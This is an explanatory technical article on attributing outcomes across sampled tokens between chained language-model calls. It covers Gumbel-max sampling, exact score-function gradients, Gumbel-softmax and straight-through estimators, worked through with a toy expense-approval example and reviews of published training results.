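# Attribution across sampled tokens between chained language-model calls

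## How sampling a token stops the gradient between two calls

Attribution scores how much an input, a token or an internal component of a machine-learning model contributed to an output. For a single neural network, the usual methods combine the derivatives of every operation between input and output to calculate how a small change anywhere inside the network would affect the result. Many newer systems chain several runs of a language model, so that the text one run produces becomes part of the next run's input. That text consists of discrete tokens, which the model usually draws at random. A drawn token has no useful derivative with respect to the probabilities it was drawn from, so derivative-based attribution cannot continue from one run to another.

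### What passes from one call to the next

A *call* is one run of a language model from an input text to an output text. The model works with a fixed vocabulary of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, usually ten thousand to a hundred thousand of them. Given the text so far, the network computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, so that a token $v$ with logit $z_v$ gets

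$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

A random draw, called the *sampling step*, then picks one token from this distribution, and the gradient stops there. The token is added to the text, the network runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the draw picks an end marker. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the network outputs a whole distribution and that choosing a word from it is a separate operation, which most accounts skip.

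Two calls form a chain when the output text of one is part of the input of the other. The text that passes between them is the *message*, written $m$. The receiving call gets only the identities of the tokens. It looks up each token in a table of vectors, called embeddings, and starts a new computation. The lookup returns the same vector whether the sending call gave that token a probability of 0.99 or 0.34. Within a single call, some differentiable path remains alongside the sampled tokens because later positions can attend to internal states from earlier positions, but no such path exists between calls.

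In an invented example, call A reads an expense claim and reports in one word whether it meets the rules. It answers yes with probability 0.6, no with probability 0.3 and maybe with probability 0.1. Call B reads that word and approves the claim with probability 0.9 after yes, 0.2 after no and 0.5 after maybe. The final outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The *downstream value* $V(m)$ is the expected final outcome after call A sends message $m$, which here equals the approval probability.

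### Gradients, graphs and the wish to look inside

The *gradient* of an output is the list of its partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes per unit of a very small change in each input or internal number. Software computes it from the *computational graph*, which *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs* (2023) defines as the directed acyclic graph that determines the operations of the forward and backward passes. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards through the graph, multiplying the local derivatives. The simplest attribution score for a component is its entry in the gradient.

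*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) extends computation graphs to programs that draw random values. Its graphs have input nodes, deterministic nodes and stochastic nodes. Each stochastic node holds a draw from a distribution that depends on the node's parents. Ordinary backpropagation suffices only when the final quantity is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters, so a sampled node between the two blocks the gradient. Two chained language-model calls form such a graph, with at least one stochastic node, and usually hundreds, between the weights of call A and the outcome of call B.

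People who study groups of language-model agents have a reason to trace influence back past the sampling step. In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) argue that failures in such groups come from information flowing between agents, which can't be seen by examining each agent alone. They describe "toxic agreement", where agents mirror and amplify one another's harmful content, and groupthink, where pressure to conform suppresses dissent that an agent would have voiced by itself. They want to know which attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text) copy harmful content from a peer, and which layers strengthen or weaken dissent. In their illustration, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group from a forum, and the problem is traced to a head in one agent that copies the other's last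 harmful token.

That scenario is hypothetical, since the paper sets out an agenda and runs no experiments. It also covers only half of the route. Existing tools can find a head that copies a token out of a peer's message, because the head operates within a single call. But the part of the peer that caused it to write the token is in an earlier call, separated from the head by a sampling step.

One can instead study the group from outside. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies information theory to data on agents' behaviour to test whether they form an integrated collective or are just separate individuals. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the record of a finished workflow to score each agent, as a whole, for its role in producing the output. These measurements are useful, but *Xeno-Interpretability*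 (2026) points out that a monitor of this sort can label collective behaviour correctly while giving only a weak account of the internal mechanisms behind it.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while trying to explain a real fault in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as a web-browsing agent on live sites and gave it a list of available actions at every step. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Each step is a call whose input includes a record of what earlier calls did, so the agent is a chain of calls to the same model. When the researchers corrupted the model's internal representation of the action list, the decision changed only if the list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before and recovered it from its history. Part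 of the explanation for those steps therefore lay in text that an earlier call had written.

They also tried to build matched pairs of runs, one valid and one faulty, by deleting the valid action the model had chosen. Only 38% of the deletions produced a made-up action, and the two runs then diverged so much that they could not be compared after one step. The study covers one model and one kind of fault, but the divergence follows from how chained calls work, because once one action differs, every later input differs too.

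### Sampling as Gumbel-max

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a talk on interpreting the long reasoning texts that models write before they answer, lists "stochastic", "discrete" and "non-differentiable" as separate difficulties. The distinction matters because randomness by itself does not stop a gradient. The *Gumbel-max* trick, an exact rewriting of the sampling step, shows this.

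For every token $v$, draw an independent noise value $G_v$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $P(G \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. A computer can produce one as $-\log(-\log U)$, with $U$ uniform between 0 and 1. Add each noise value to the corresponding logit and emit the token with the largest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \,(z_v + G_v).$$

The result follows the softmax probabilities exactly, and the proof is short. For token $v$ to win with a total of $x$, its own total must land at $x$, which has density $e^{z_v - x}\exp(-e^{z_v - x})$, and every other total must fall below $x$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{z_u - x})$ for each other token $u$. Multiply these together, write $S$ for $\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and integrate over all $x$:

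$$\int e^{z_v - x} \exp(-S e^{-x})\, dx = \frac{e^{z_v}}{S}.$$

Aboulalaâ adds that modern implementations favour this method because it needs only one parallel pass over the vocabulary. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses it to split generation into a deterministic computation of logits and random noise that does not depend on the model. This split is useful for attribution because, once the noise is fixed, the whole text is a deterministic function of the logits.

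In the expense example, we can use the logarithms of the three probabilities as logits: −0.511 for yes, −1.204 for no and −2.303 for maybe. With the noise fixed at 0.20, 0.70 and 1.10, the totals are −0.311, −0.504 and −1.203, so yes wins by 0.193. If we raise the logit of no by 0.1, yes still wins, the message is the same, and call B still approves with probability 0.9. If we raise it by 0.2 instead, no wins and the approval probability drops to 0.2. As the logit of no increases in this run, the approval probability stays at 0.9, jumps down to 0.2, and stays there. Its derivative with respect to that logit is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

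Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, also note that the step function, the simplest function with a jump, has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, which makes it hard to use in a network trained by backpropagation. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026), which uses Gumbel noise to choose routes through a decision graph, attributes the break in gradient flow to the zero derivative of the hard maximum.

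Zero is the correct derivative for this one run, but a poor guide to the system. If we raise the logit of "no" by 0.01 and repeat 10,000 runs with the same noise, about 9,979 emit the same token as before. Roughly 18 switch from "yes" to "no", each lowering the approval probability by 0.7, and roughly 3 switch from "maybe" to "no", each lowering it by 0.3. The total loss is 13.5 approvals in 10,000 runs, or 0.00135 per run. Dividing by the 0.01 change in the logit gives a slope of −0.135. The expected outcome therefore has a nonzero derivative, which comes entirely from the rare runs where a small change in the logit changes the sampled token.

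Computing the derivative in each run and then averaging therefore gives 0 instead of the correct value, −0.135, which is the derivative of the average outcome. Schulman and colleagues state that swapping differentiation and averaging is valid only if the outcome is a continuous function of the parameter for every fixed value of the noise.

Removing the randomness does not restore the gradient. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the largest logit, call A outputs "yes" every time, and a small change to any logit has no effect. If call A instead passed on a real number plus random noise, and call B used that number smoothly, the derivative would pass through despite the noise. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) describes agents that exchange differentiable internal states instead of text, which lets gradients reach every stage of the pipeline. Someone designing a new system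 could do this, but for someone inspecting a system that already communicates in text, it would replace the thing they meant to study. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces Gumbel-max's choice of the largest total with a softmax, also changes the system, but less.

### The chain as a program, and its exact gradient

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, describe chained calls as a probabilistic program: ordinary code in which some of the variables hold strings, and a language model supplies the distribution of each string given the ones before it. Their basic case has a question $Q$, an intermediate thought $T$ and an answer $A$. The probability of an answer is a sum over every thought the model might have had,

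$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_T p(A \mid T, Q)\, p(T \mid Q).$$

The program may also contain loops, branches and calls to outside tools. In one experiment, the 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA plays both agents, Alice and Bob, in a game of Twenty Questions. Bob asks yes-or-no questions about a hidden concept and Alice answers them, until Bob guesses correctly or runs out of turns. LaMDA solved 29% of the tasks. The number of calls in such a program depends on the sampled text, so a different token early on can change which later calls happen.

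In *NeuroMAS*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) treat a group of agents in nearly the same way, as a layered network whose hidden states are sampled messages. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of each agent's output given the text it received. They state that they cannot differentiate the reward through sampled tokens, so they train the agents with the score-function estimator.

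For two calls the program view gives a precise target that any attribution method can aim at. The expected outcome is

$$J = \sum_m P(m)\, V(m).$$

Let $z$ be some number inside call A: a logit, the activation of a neuron, the output of an attention head. If the message is the only thing that passes to call B, then $z$ can affect the outcome only by changing which messages are likely. $V(m)$ stays put, because call B does the same thing with a given text whatever went on in the call that wrote it. Hence

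$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \sum_m \frac{dP(m)}{dz}\, V(m).$$

The message changes in jumps as $z$ varies, but the probability of each message changes smoothly. The formula differentiates only the probability, so it contains no derivative of call B. Call B could be a web search or a person, as long as it has some average response to each text. Schulman and colleagues note that, in general, whatever comes after a sampled node need not be differentiable, and its probabilities need not be known.

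The condition about the message fails for the question in the question-thought-answer program. The question enters both calls, so changing $Q$ would change both $P(m)$ and $V(m)$, and the gradient would need the extra term $\sum_m P(m)\, dV(m)/dz$. The same is true of a weight when both calls run on the same model. An activation computed inside call A affects the second call only through the message, so the short formula is complete.

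With three possible messages, the sum is easy to compute. For a one-token message, the softmax derivative reduces the gradient for the logit of token $k$ to $P(k)\,(V(k) - J)$, the token's probability times the amount by which its value $V(k)$ exceeds the average $J$.

| Message | $P(m)$ | $V(m)$ | $P(m)\,V(m)$ | $V(m) - J$ | Gradient of $J$ for this logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
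| no | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.45 | −0.135 |
| maybe | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

The fourth column adds up to $J = 0.65$. The gradients add up to zero because raising all three logits by the same amount does not change the probabilities. The entry for "no" is −0.135, the same value we got by counting switched runs.

Once we have these three numbers, ordinary backpropagation handles the rest of call A, so the only difficulty is at the boundary between the calls. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of yes and 0.5 to the logit of no for each unit of its activation. Its exact gradient is 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.0825.

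Nobody can compute the sum at that boundary for real messages. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token messages, and agents commonly send each other messages of hundreds of tokens. Each term also needs its own $V(m)$, an average over everything call B and any later calls might write. Dohan and colleagues concede that one cannot sum over all strings $T$ in practice. The usual substitutes they mention are the most probable thought that a search can find or a few sampled thoughts. A single sample gives little information about the distribution it came from. Bogdan and Macar, who study reasoning texts, treat the text a model wrote as one draw and sample many more to see what the distribution looks like.

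Sensitivities can be computed exactly if each variable has only a few possible values. *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, by Richardson, Feng and colleagues, translates a written piece of reasoning into a small program with one true-or-false variable per step. In its example, three steps have probabilities 0.86, 0.96 and 0.53, and the answer "no" requires all three, so its probability is their product, about 0.44. The exact sensitivities of that probability to the three step probabilities are about 0.51, 0.46 and 0.83. But the program covers only whether each written step holds. It leaves out the other things the model could have written, and those alternatives made the sum over messages impossible.

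### Three questions about the same run

When there is a sampling step between two model calls, "What did this component contribute?" can mean several things, and the answers differ even in a system with three messages.

*Logit-level attribution* explains why call A produced a particular token in terms of what came before it. Suppose the run produced "maybe". The gradient of $\log P(\text{maybe})$ with respect to the three logits is −0.6 for "yes", −0.3 for "no" and +0.9 for "maybe". These numbers don't depend on call B, so they would stay the same even if every decision call B makes were reversed.

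The gradients in the table show how the expected outcome would shift if each logit were raised. The logit of *maybe*, which had by far the largest positive score earlier, now has a gradient of −0.015, so raising it makes approval very slightly less likely on average. If call B reversed its decisions, every sign in the table would flip. The gradients describe the system over all its possible runs, so they are the same whether this run produced *yes*, *no* or *maybe*.

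Whether this run would have ended differently depends on the sampling noise. With noise values of 0.20, 0.70 and 1.10, raising the logit of "no" by 0.1 would not have changed the message, but raising it by 0.2 would have. The final verdict might still have been the same, because call B also samples, and it approves one claim in five after reading "no". A full answer requires the noise from both calls, which one can record and replay.

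Ravfogel and colleagues take the distinction behind the last two questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning, which separates interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention changes the system to see what new runs look like, while a counterfactual is what a particular past run would have been if the system had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues add that the probabilities alone do not determine a counterfactual, because two ways of sampling can agree on every probability, before and after every intervention, and still give different counterfactuals for an individual run.

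Gumbel-max is fairly conservative about changing the sampled token when the probabilities change. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, where A was sampled. If a change moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same noise must produce A again, because A has become more likely relative to B.

Other samplers don't guarantee this. One common method lays the tokens end to end on a line of length 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point on the line. If the tokens in the expense example are in the order no, yes, maybe, a point at 0.91 gives maybe. Doubling the odds of no against the other two tokens makes no and yes each take up 0.4615 of the line, so the segment for yes now ends at 0.923 and the same point gives yes. This switch could not happen under Gumbel-max,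 because the totals for yes and maybe did not change, so a run that gave maybe could only stay there or move to no. The expected outcome after the change is 0.546 with either sampler.

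## Replacing the sampled token with a smooth mixture

The exact gradient at the boundary between two calls requires the downstream value of every message that call A might have sent. A relaxed surrogate avoids this by replacing each sampled token with a weighted mixture of tokens. The weights vary smoothly with call A's logits, so backpropagation can run from the final outcome through call B, across the message and into call A.

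### What one backward pass offers

Most work on relaxation is about training models, where the main alternative is the score-function estimator, which weights the gradient of a sampled text's log-probability by the outcome. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, says that such estimates often need hundreds or thousands of samples to become reliable. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, attribute the difference between the methods to how much information each takes from a run. The score-function estimator takes a single number, the outcome, from everything after the sampling step, while backpropagation takes a vector with one slope for each token the model could have chosen. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, describe such backpropagated gradients as "rich with counterfactual information", because they include an estimate for the tokens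 that the model did not pick.

A smooth mixture is even more attractive for attribution, because one backward pass gives the derivative of the outcome with respect to every logit, neuron and attention head in both calls. Switching off components one at a time takes at least one new run per component, and usually many, because the runs are random.

### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

Maddison and colleagues published the standard relaxation in the same month as Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and the two groups found it independently. This relaxation, *Gumbel-softmax*, takes the noisy totals $z_v + G_v$ from Gumbel-max and puts them through a softmax at a temperature $\tau$:

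$$y_v = \frac{\exp((z_v + G_v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp((z_u + G_u)/\tau)}.$$

The result is a soft token, a set of weights that add up to 1. The largest weight always falls on the token that Gumbel-max would have picked with the same noise. As the temperature approaches 0, that weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

For the earlier run of the expense example, with totals of −0.311, −0.504 and −1.203, the soft token at temperature 1 is 0.448 yes, 0.369 no and 0.183 maybe. At 0.1 it is 0.873 yes and 0.127 no, with almost no maybe, and at 0.01 it is almost entirely yes.

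Suppose call B responds to a mixture with the weighted average of its three approval probabilities. For this noise, the derivative of the approval probability with respect to the logit of "no" is −0.136 at temperature 1, −0.77 at 0.1 and about −0.0000003 at 0.01. (The first figure is close to the exact −0.135 by chance.) At a very low temperature, nearly every run gives a derivative of almost zero, as the hard system does, and a rare run with a near-tie gives a very large one. Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which lower temperatures bring the samples closer to real tokens but make the gradients vary more. They start training at a high temperature and gradually lower it to a small value above zero.

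The temperature also determines which system the gradient describes. Maddison and colleagues note that their gradients are unbiased for the continuous system and biased for the discrete one. Gumbel-softmax therefore gives correct attributions for calls that exchange mixtures, but the calls being inspected exchange sampled tokens. The average mixture matches the token probabilities only as the temperature approaches zero.

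A mixture can also carry far more information than a token, which conveys at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits when there are three options. A model trained on mixtures may learn to rely on the extra information in their exact weights, and it then performs worse when single tokens replace the mixtures. This drop in performance is the selection gap. As a conservative safeguard, Maddison and colleagues suggest a temperature of at most $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ options, because the distribution of mixtures then has no peak away from the pure tokens. This limit is 0.5 for three tokens but 0.00002 for a vocabulary of 50,000, where the gradients would be useless.

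### Hard token forward, smooth derivative backward

The *straight-through estimator* keeps the real token in the forward pass. Yoshua Bengio, Nicholas Léonard and Aaron Courville proposed it in 2013, and Liu and colleagues trace the underlying idea back to the perceptron of the 1950s. Write $D$ for the sampled token as a list of zeros with a single 1, $P$ for the softmax probabilities and $f$ for the outcome as a function of what call B reads. The estimate is

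$$\frac{\partial f(D)}{\partial D} \cdot \frac{dP}{dz}.$$

The left factor is the slope of call B's response at the token it actually received, and the right factor is the derivative of the probabilities. The chain rule would need a third factor between them, the derivative of the sampled token with respect to the probabilities, which the estimator replaces with the identity.

Programmers get this behaviour from a *stop-gradient* function, written $\text{sg}$, which returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. For any smooth vector $y$, they give call B

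$$y_{\text{ST}} = D - \text{sg}(y) + y.$$

In the forward pass the last two terms cancel, so call B receives the real token $D$. In the backward pass $D$ and $\text{sg}(y)$ contribute no gradient, so the gradient flows only through $y$. Setting $y$ to the probabilities $P$ gives the estimator above. Setting it to the Gumbel-softmax mixture, with $D$ as that mixture's largest entry, gives the straight-through Gumbel-softmax of Jang and colleagues. Its temperature affects only the gradient, because the forward pass always draws an ordinary sample.

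Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, point out that straight-through methods never evaluate $f$ on a mixture and only need $f$ to have a slope at each pure token. But that slope depends entirely on how $f$ behaves at nearby points, where the discrete system never evaluates $f$.

### A backward pass through two calls

Nel's formulas for a language model and a reward model also apply to any two calls. At each position in the message, call A produces a vector $y$ with one entry per vocabulary token. Call B has an embedding table $E$ with one row per token, and it reads the weighted average $y^\top E$. For a single hard token, this average is that token's row, so a straight-through method leaves the forward pass unchanged. Call A reads an average of its own embeddings, with the same weights, before it computes the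 next position.

The backward pass starts from a smooth number at the end, such as the probability that call B gives to "approve". Backpropagation through call B yields a vector $h$, the slope of that number with respect to the embedding at one position of the message. The slope for the weight on token $v$ is then the dot product

$$g_v = E_v \cdot h,$$

so one matrix multiplication scores every token that could have stood at that position. The softmax derivative (at temperature 1, with $y = P$) turns these scores into gradients for call A's logits:

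$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} \approx P(k)\,\Big(g_k - \sum_u P(u)\, g_u\Big).$$

For a one-token message, the exact gradient was $P(k)\,(V(k) - J)$, where $J$ is the average of $V$. The straight-through formula has the same form, with the slope $g_k$ in place of the downstream value $V(k)$. Straight-through therefore uses call B's slope at one token to estimate the values of all the others. Ordinary backpropagation then continues from the logits into call A's neurons and attention heads. In a longer message, it also runs from later tokens to earlier ones, because call A read the earlier tokens while writing the later ones.

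All this requires the weights of both models, which rules out any model that a company offers only as a text service. Every step between the calls must also have a derivative, which excludes web searches and code that checks whether the message equals "yes". If the program sends "maybe" to a human reviewer and everything else to call B, the backward pass follows whichever branch this run took and misses the effect of switching branches.

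The vocabularies must match as well, since the entries of $y$ refer to call A's tokens and call B needs an embedding for each. Nel met this condition by giving the reward model the same architecture and vocabulary as the generator. Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so the mixture weights from one can't be applied directly to the other's embeddings.

The remaining problem is memory. With Nel's vocabulary size of about 32,000, a 64-token message needs about two million weights, and backpropagation also needs the intermediate results of both models. Nel saves memory by recomputing some of those results and by applying Gumbel-softmax only to the 256 largest logits at each position. Every other token at that position therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero, however much it would have changed call B's decision.

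### What call B does between the tokens

The discrete system determines call B's response to three inputs only, the pure tokens yes, no and maybe. A relaxation needs a response to every mixture. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the weights on yes, no and maybe. Two possible functions are

$$f_1 = 0.9a + 0.2b + 0.5c \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2 = 0.9a^2 + 0.2b^2 + 0.5c^2.$$

Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so both functions give call B's real approval probabilities at the pure tokens. No experiment with real messages could distinguish the two functions, and the exact gradient for the logit of yes is 0.15 for both.

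The straight-through estimate needs the derivatives of the three probabilities with respect to the logit of yes. They are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for yes, −0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18 for no and −0.6 × 0.1 = −0.06 for maybe. The slopes of $f_1$ are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 everywhere, so every run gives

$$0.9 \times 0.24 - 0.2 \times 0.18 - 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.15.$$

The slopes of $f_2$ are $1.8a$, $0.4b$ and $1.0c$. At a pure token, only the slope for that token is nonzero.

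| Sampled message | Probability | Slopes of $f_2$ | Estimate with $f_1$ | Estimate with $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.6 | 1.8, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 1.8 × 0.24 = 0.432 |
| no | 0.3 | 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 × (−0.18) = −0.072 |
| maybe | 0.1 | 0, 0, 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.0 × (−0.06) = −0.06 |

With $f_2$, the average over runs is 0.6 × 0.432 − 0.3 × 0.072 − 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.2316, which is 54% too high. More runs would reduce the noise in the estimate but would not remove this error.

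Agreement at the pure tokens doesn't limit the error either. Subtracting $0.15\sin(2\pi a)$ from $f_1$ leaves its values at the pure tokens at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 and keeps it between 0 and 1 for every mixture. But it lowers the slope with respect to $a$ by 0.942 at all three pure tokens, which changes the straight-through estimate to 0.15 − 0.942 × 0.24 = −0.076. This gradient has the wrong sign, because raising the logit of yes makes approval more likely.

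Plain Gumbel-softmax can fail in the same way. *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions* (2018) includes a toy problem with a single yes-or-no variable, where the Gumbel-softmax gradient has the wrong sign over a wide range of probabilities, so training with that gradient moves away from the true minimum.

In 2016, Maddison and colleagues objected that nobody had shown straight-through gradients to be the gradient of any loss. Liu and colleagues later proved how these gradients approximate the exact one. The exact gradient can be written as a weighted sum of differences in value between the sampled token and each alternative, and straight-through, on average, replaces each difference with a linear prediction from the slope at the sampled token. With $f_2$, if call A samples yes, the predicted change in approval probability from switching to no is −1.8, but the true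 change is −0.7. If it samples no, the predicted change from switching to yes is −0.4, but the true change is +0.7.

A real language model's weights determine its response to any averaged embedding, so we can't choose whether it behaves like $f_1$ or $f_2$. But its training text contained only whole tokens, so training didn't directly require its response between them to be close to linear. Experiments are needed to find out how trained models react to soft tokens.

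### Attempts to reduce the error

Liu and colleagues use their analysis to build a better estimator, ReinMax, which predicts each difference from the average of the slopes at both tokens. In the example, the two slopes between yes and no give predictions of 1.8 and −0.4, which average to 0.7, the true difference. The average is also exact for the other pairs, so ReinMax recovers 0.15 with $f_2$. If we use cubes instead of squares, every predicted difference is 1.5 times the true one, and ReinMax gives 0.225, compared with 0.347 for straight-through.

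ReinMax still needs only one forward and one backward pass. In each run it uses the slope at the sampled token, but it evaluates part of the softmax derivative halfway between the probabilities $P$ and the sampled token $D$, and the average over runs is correct. It was tested on variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few discrete codes and then reconstruct it. With 4,096 possible combinations of codes, the exact gradient could be computed, and ReinMax followed its direction more closely than the other estimators did. Averaged over six code sizes, the training loss was 103.21 for ReinMax, 105.20 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 116.72 for plain straight-through.

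However, ReinMax's estimates vary more than straight-through's. With $f_1$, straight-through gives 0.15 in every run, while ReinMax gives 0.125 after yes, 0.21 after no and 0.12 after maybe, with an average of 0.15. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) drew 1,024 samples for the same images on a trained autoencoder and measured a standard deviation of 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for straight-through.

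Wang and Bui also explain the bias geometrically. If we plot the slope of $f$ along a straight line from one token to another, the area under the curve is the difference in value between the two tokens. Straight-through approximates this area with a rectangle, using the slope at one end, while ReinMax uses the slopes at both ends to form a trapezium. A more accurate rule would need either the slope at the midpoint, which is a mixture that $f$ was not designed to take as input, or second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks. They conclude that the trapezium is about the best approximation available from slopes at the tokens alone.

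Their two estimators, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, reduce the scatter by averaging over Gumbel noise consistent with the sampled token. Both have more bias than ReinMax, yet one or the other had a lower test loss for five of the six code sizes, usually by less than one unit. Accepting more bias for less scatter can help training, but it is less useful for attribution, because an analyst can average out scatter by repeating the run but can't remove bias that way.

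*Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (Shah, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the forward and backward passes separate temperatures. The forward temperature controls how randomly the network samples, and the backward temperature controls how widely the gradient spreads over the options. The best forward and backward temperatures were 0.1 and 0.7 for a network of binary neurons, 2.0 and 0.5 for an autoencoder, and 0.1 and 2.0 for a network of logic gates. In the binary network, 11% of the neurons received negligible gradients at the end of training, compared with 60% with straight-through Gumbel-softmax.

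Someone inspecting an existing chain has much less freedom, because the forward temperature is part of the system. Changing only the backward temperature introduces its own error. At a backward temperature of 2, the estimate for the logit of yes falls from 0.15 to 0.074, even with the well-behaved $f_1$.

*Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* (Hooper and Shekhovtsov, 2026) defines a family that includes many of the existing estimators, sets explicit limits on the bias, and derives the member with the lowest variance within those limits. It reports a better balance of bias and variance on synthetic problems and better training of autoencoders. Like the other estimators, the derived estimator relies on an approximate chain rule.

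### Chains that people have trained this way

Researchers were passing gradients through discrete messages between two networks well before current language models. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained a sender to describe an image in a message of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a receiver to pick out that image among 127 others. When they trained with plain Gumbel-softmax mixtures and tested with discrete symbols, the success rate dropped by up to 20%, so they switched to the straight-through version. REINFORCE, the basic score-function method, usually needed five times as many updates, but it did better when messages were a single symbol long. Havrylov and Titov speculate that in such an easy setting, being unbiased matters more than having low variance.

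They also checked their biased gradient against the true one by moving the parameters a tiny step forwards and backwards along the estimated direction, with the same Gumbel noise, and measuring how the loss changed. After 400 updates, the angle between the two gradients was below 90 degrees more than 99% of the time. Under suitable conditions, that is enough for training to converge.

Attribution needs an accurate value for each component, so a gradient that points in roughly the right direction is not enough. With $f_2$, the straight-through gradients for yes, no and maybe are 0.2316, −0.1722 and −0.0594, and the exact ones are 0.15, −0.135 and −0.015. The angle between the two gradients is only about 9 degrees, yet the score for maybe is about four times its exact value. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logit of maybe and 0.2 to the logit of yes for each unit of its activation. Its exact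 gradient is 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.015 = 0.015, so it slightly favours approval. Its straight-through gradient is 0.2 × 0.2316 − 0.0594 = −0.013, so it appears to work against approval.

*TokenChain* (Wang and Nakamura, 2025) comes closer to two chained calls, since its two models do different jobs. The first converts speech tokens into text. The second, built like a small language model, predicts the original speech tokens from that text. The two share a text vocabulary of 5,000 entries. The second model always receives hard tokens in the forward pass. In the backward pass, a straight-through estimator, with or without Gumbel noise, carries its error back through the text to the first model.

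Comparing against a recogniser that had the same training but no feedback from the second model isolates the effect of this gradient. After 12 passes through a large set of audiobook recordings, the feedback lowered the share of misrecognised words from 5.0% to 4.4% on clear speech and from 13.8% to 12.8% on harder speech. On recorded talks, the share fell from 13.5% to 12.6%. The paper's headline reduction of 56% on the talks is measured from the 29.0% error of a recogniser that had not yet trained on them, so ordinary training accounts for most of it. The gains from feedback are small but consistent, and they show that a straight-through gradient can carry useful information from one model to another through text.

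The results also depended on the surrogate. On the audiobooks, Wang and Nakamura had the second model turn text into speech, had another recogniser transcribe it, and counted the errors. The error rate was 11.78% without chain training, 10.41% with plain straight-through and 15.52% with Gumbel-softmax at temperature 0.75, although both surrogates had improved the chain's own recogniser. Someone reading attributions from such a chain would have to choose a surrogate without a test loss as a guide.

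GRADE applies the method to a modern language model. Nel trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, and a second model of the same type scored the sentiment. Training lasted 250 steps, with continuations of at most 64 tokens. Nel compared GRADE with REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model.

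| Method | Test reward | Gradient spread |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| GRADE with plain Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not given |

Nel attributes the straight-through version's success to its low spread. The paper's table labels these figures variances, while the text calls them standard deviations. If they are variances, the standard deviations of straight-through and REINFORCE differ by a factor of about four instead of about seventeen. The figures are also absolute, so a method with smaller gradients would show a smaller spread even if its signal were no clearer.

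The results for plain Gumbel-softmax are a bigger problem for the argument. Nel gives a proof sketch for a general proposition that, under mild conditions on the reward, the Gumbel-softmax gradient has no more variance than the policy gradient. In the experiment, however, plain Gumbel-softmax had a spread more than a thousand times that of REINFORCE, and its gradients sometimes exploded. Nel attributes this to the mismatch between soft and hard tokens. The temperature was meant to fall from 2.0 to 0.5, but by the end of training it had reached only about 1.82. At that temperature, the same run of the expense example would send call B a blend of 40% yes, 36% no and 24% maybe.

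Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *GeoMotionGPT* with a system that encodes human movement as tokens for a language model. When they removed straight-through and trained on the mixtures alone, late training became unstable and 323 of the 512 movement codes went unused. Relaxation therefore does not guarantee low variance. Both projects needed a hard token in the forward pass to keep training stable.

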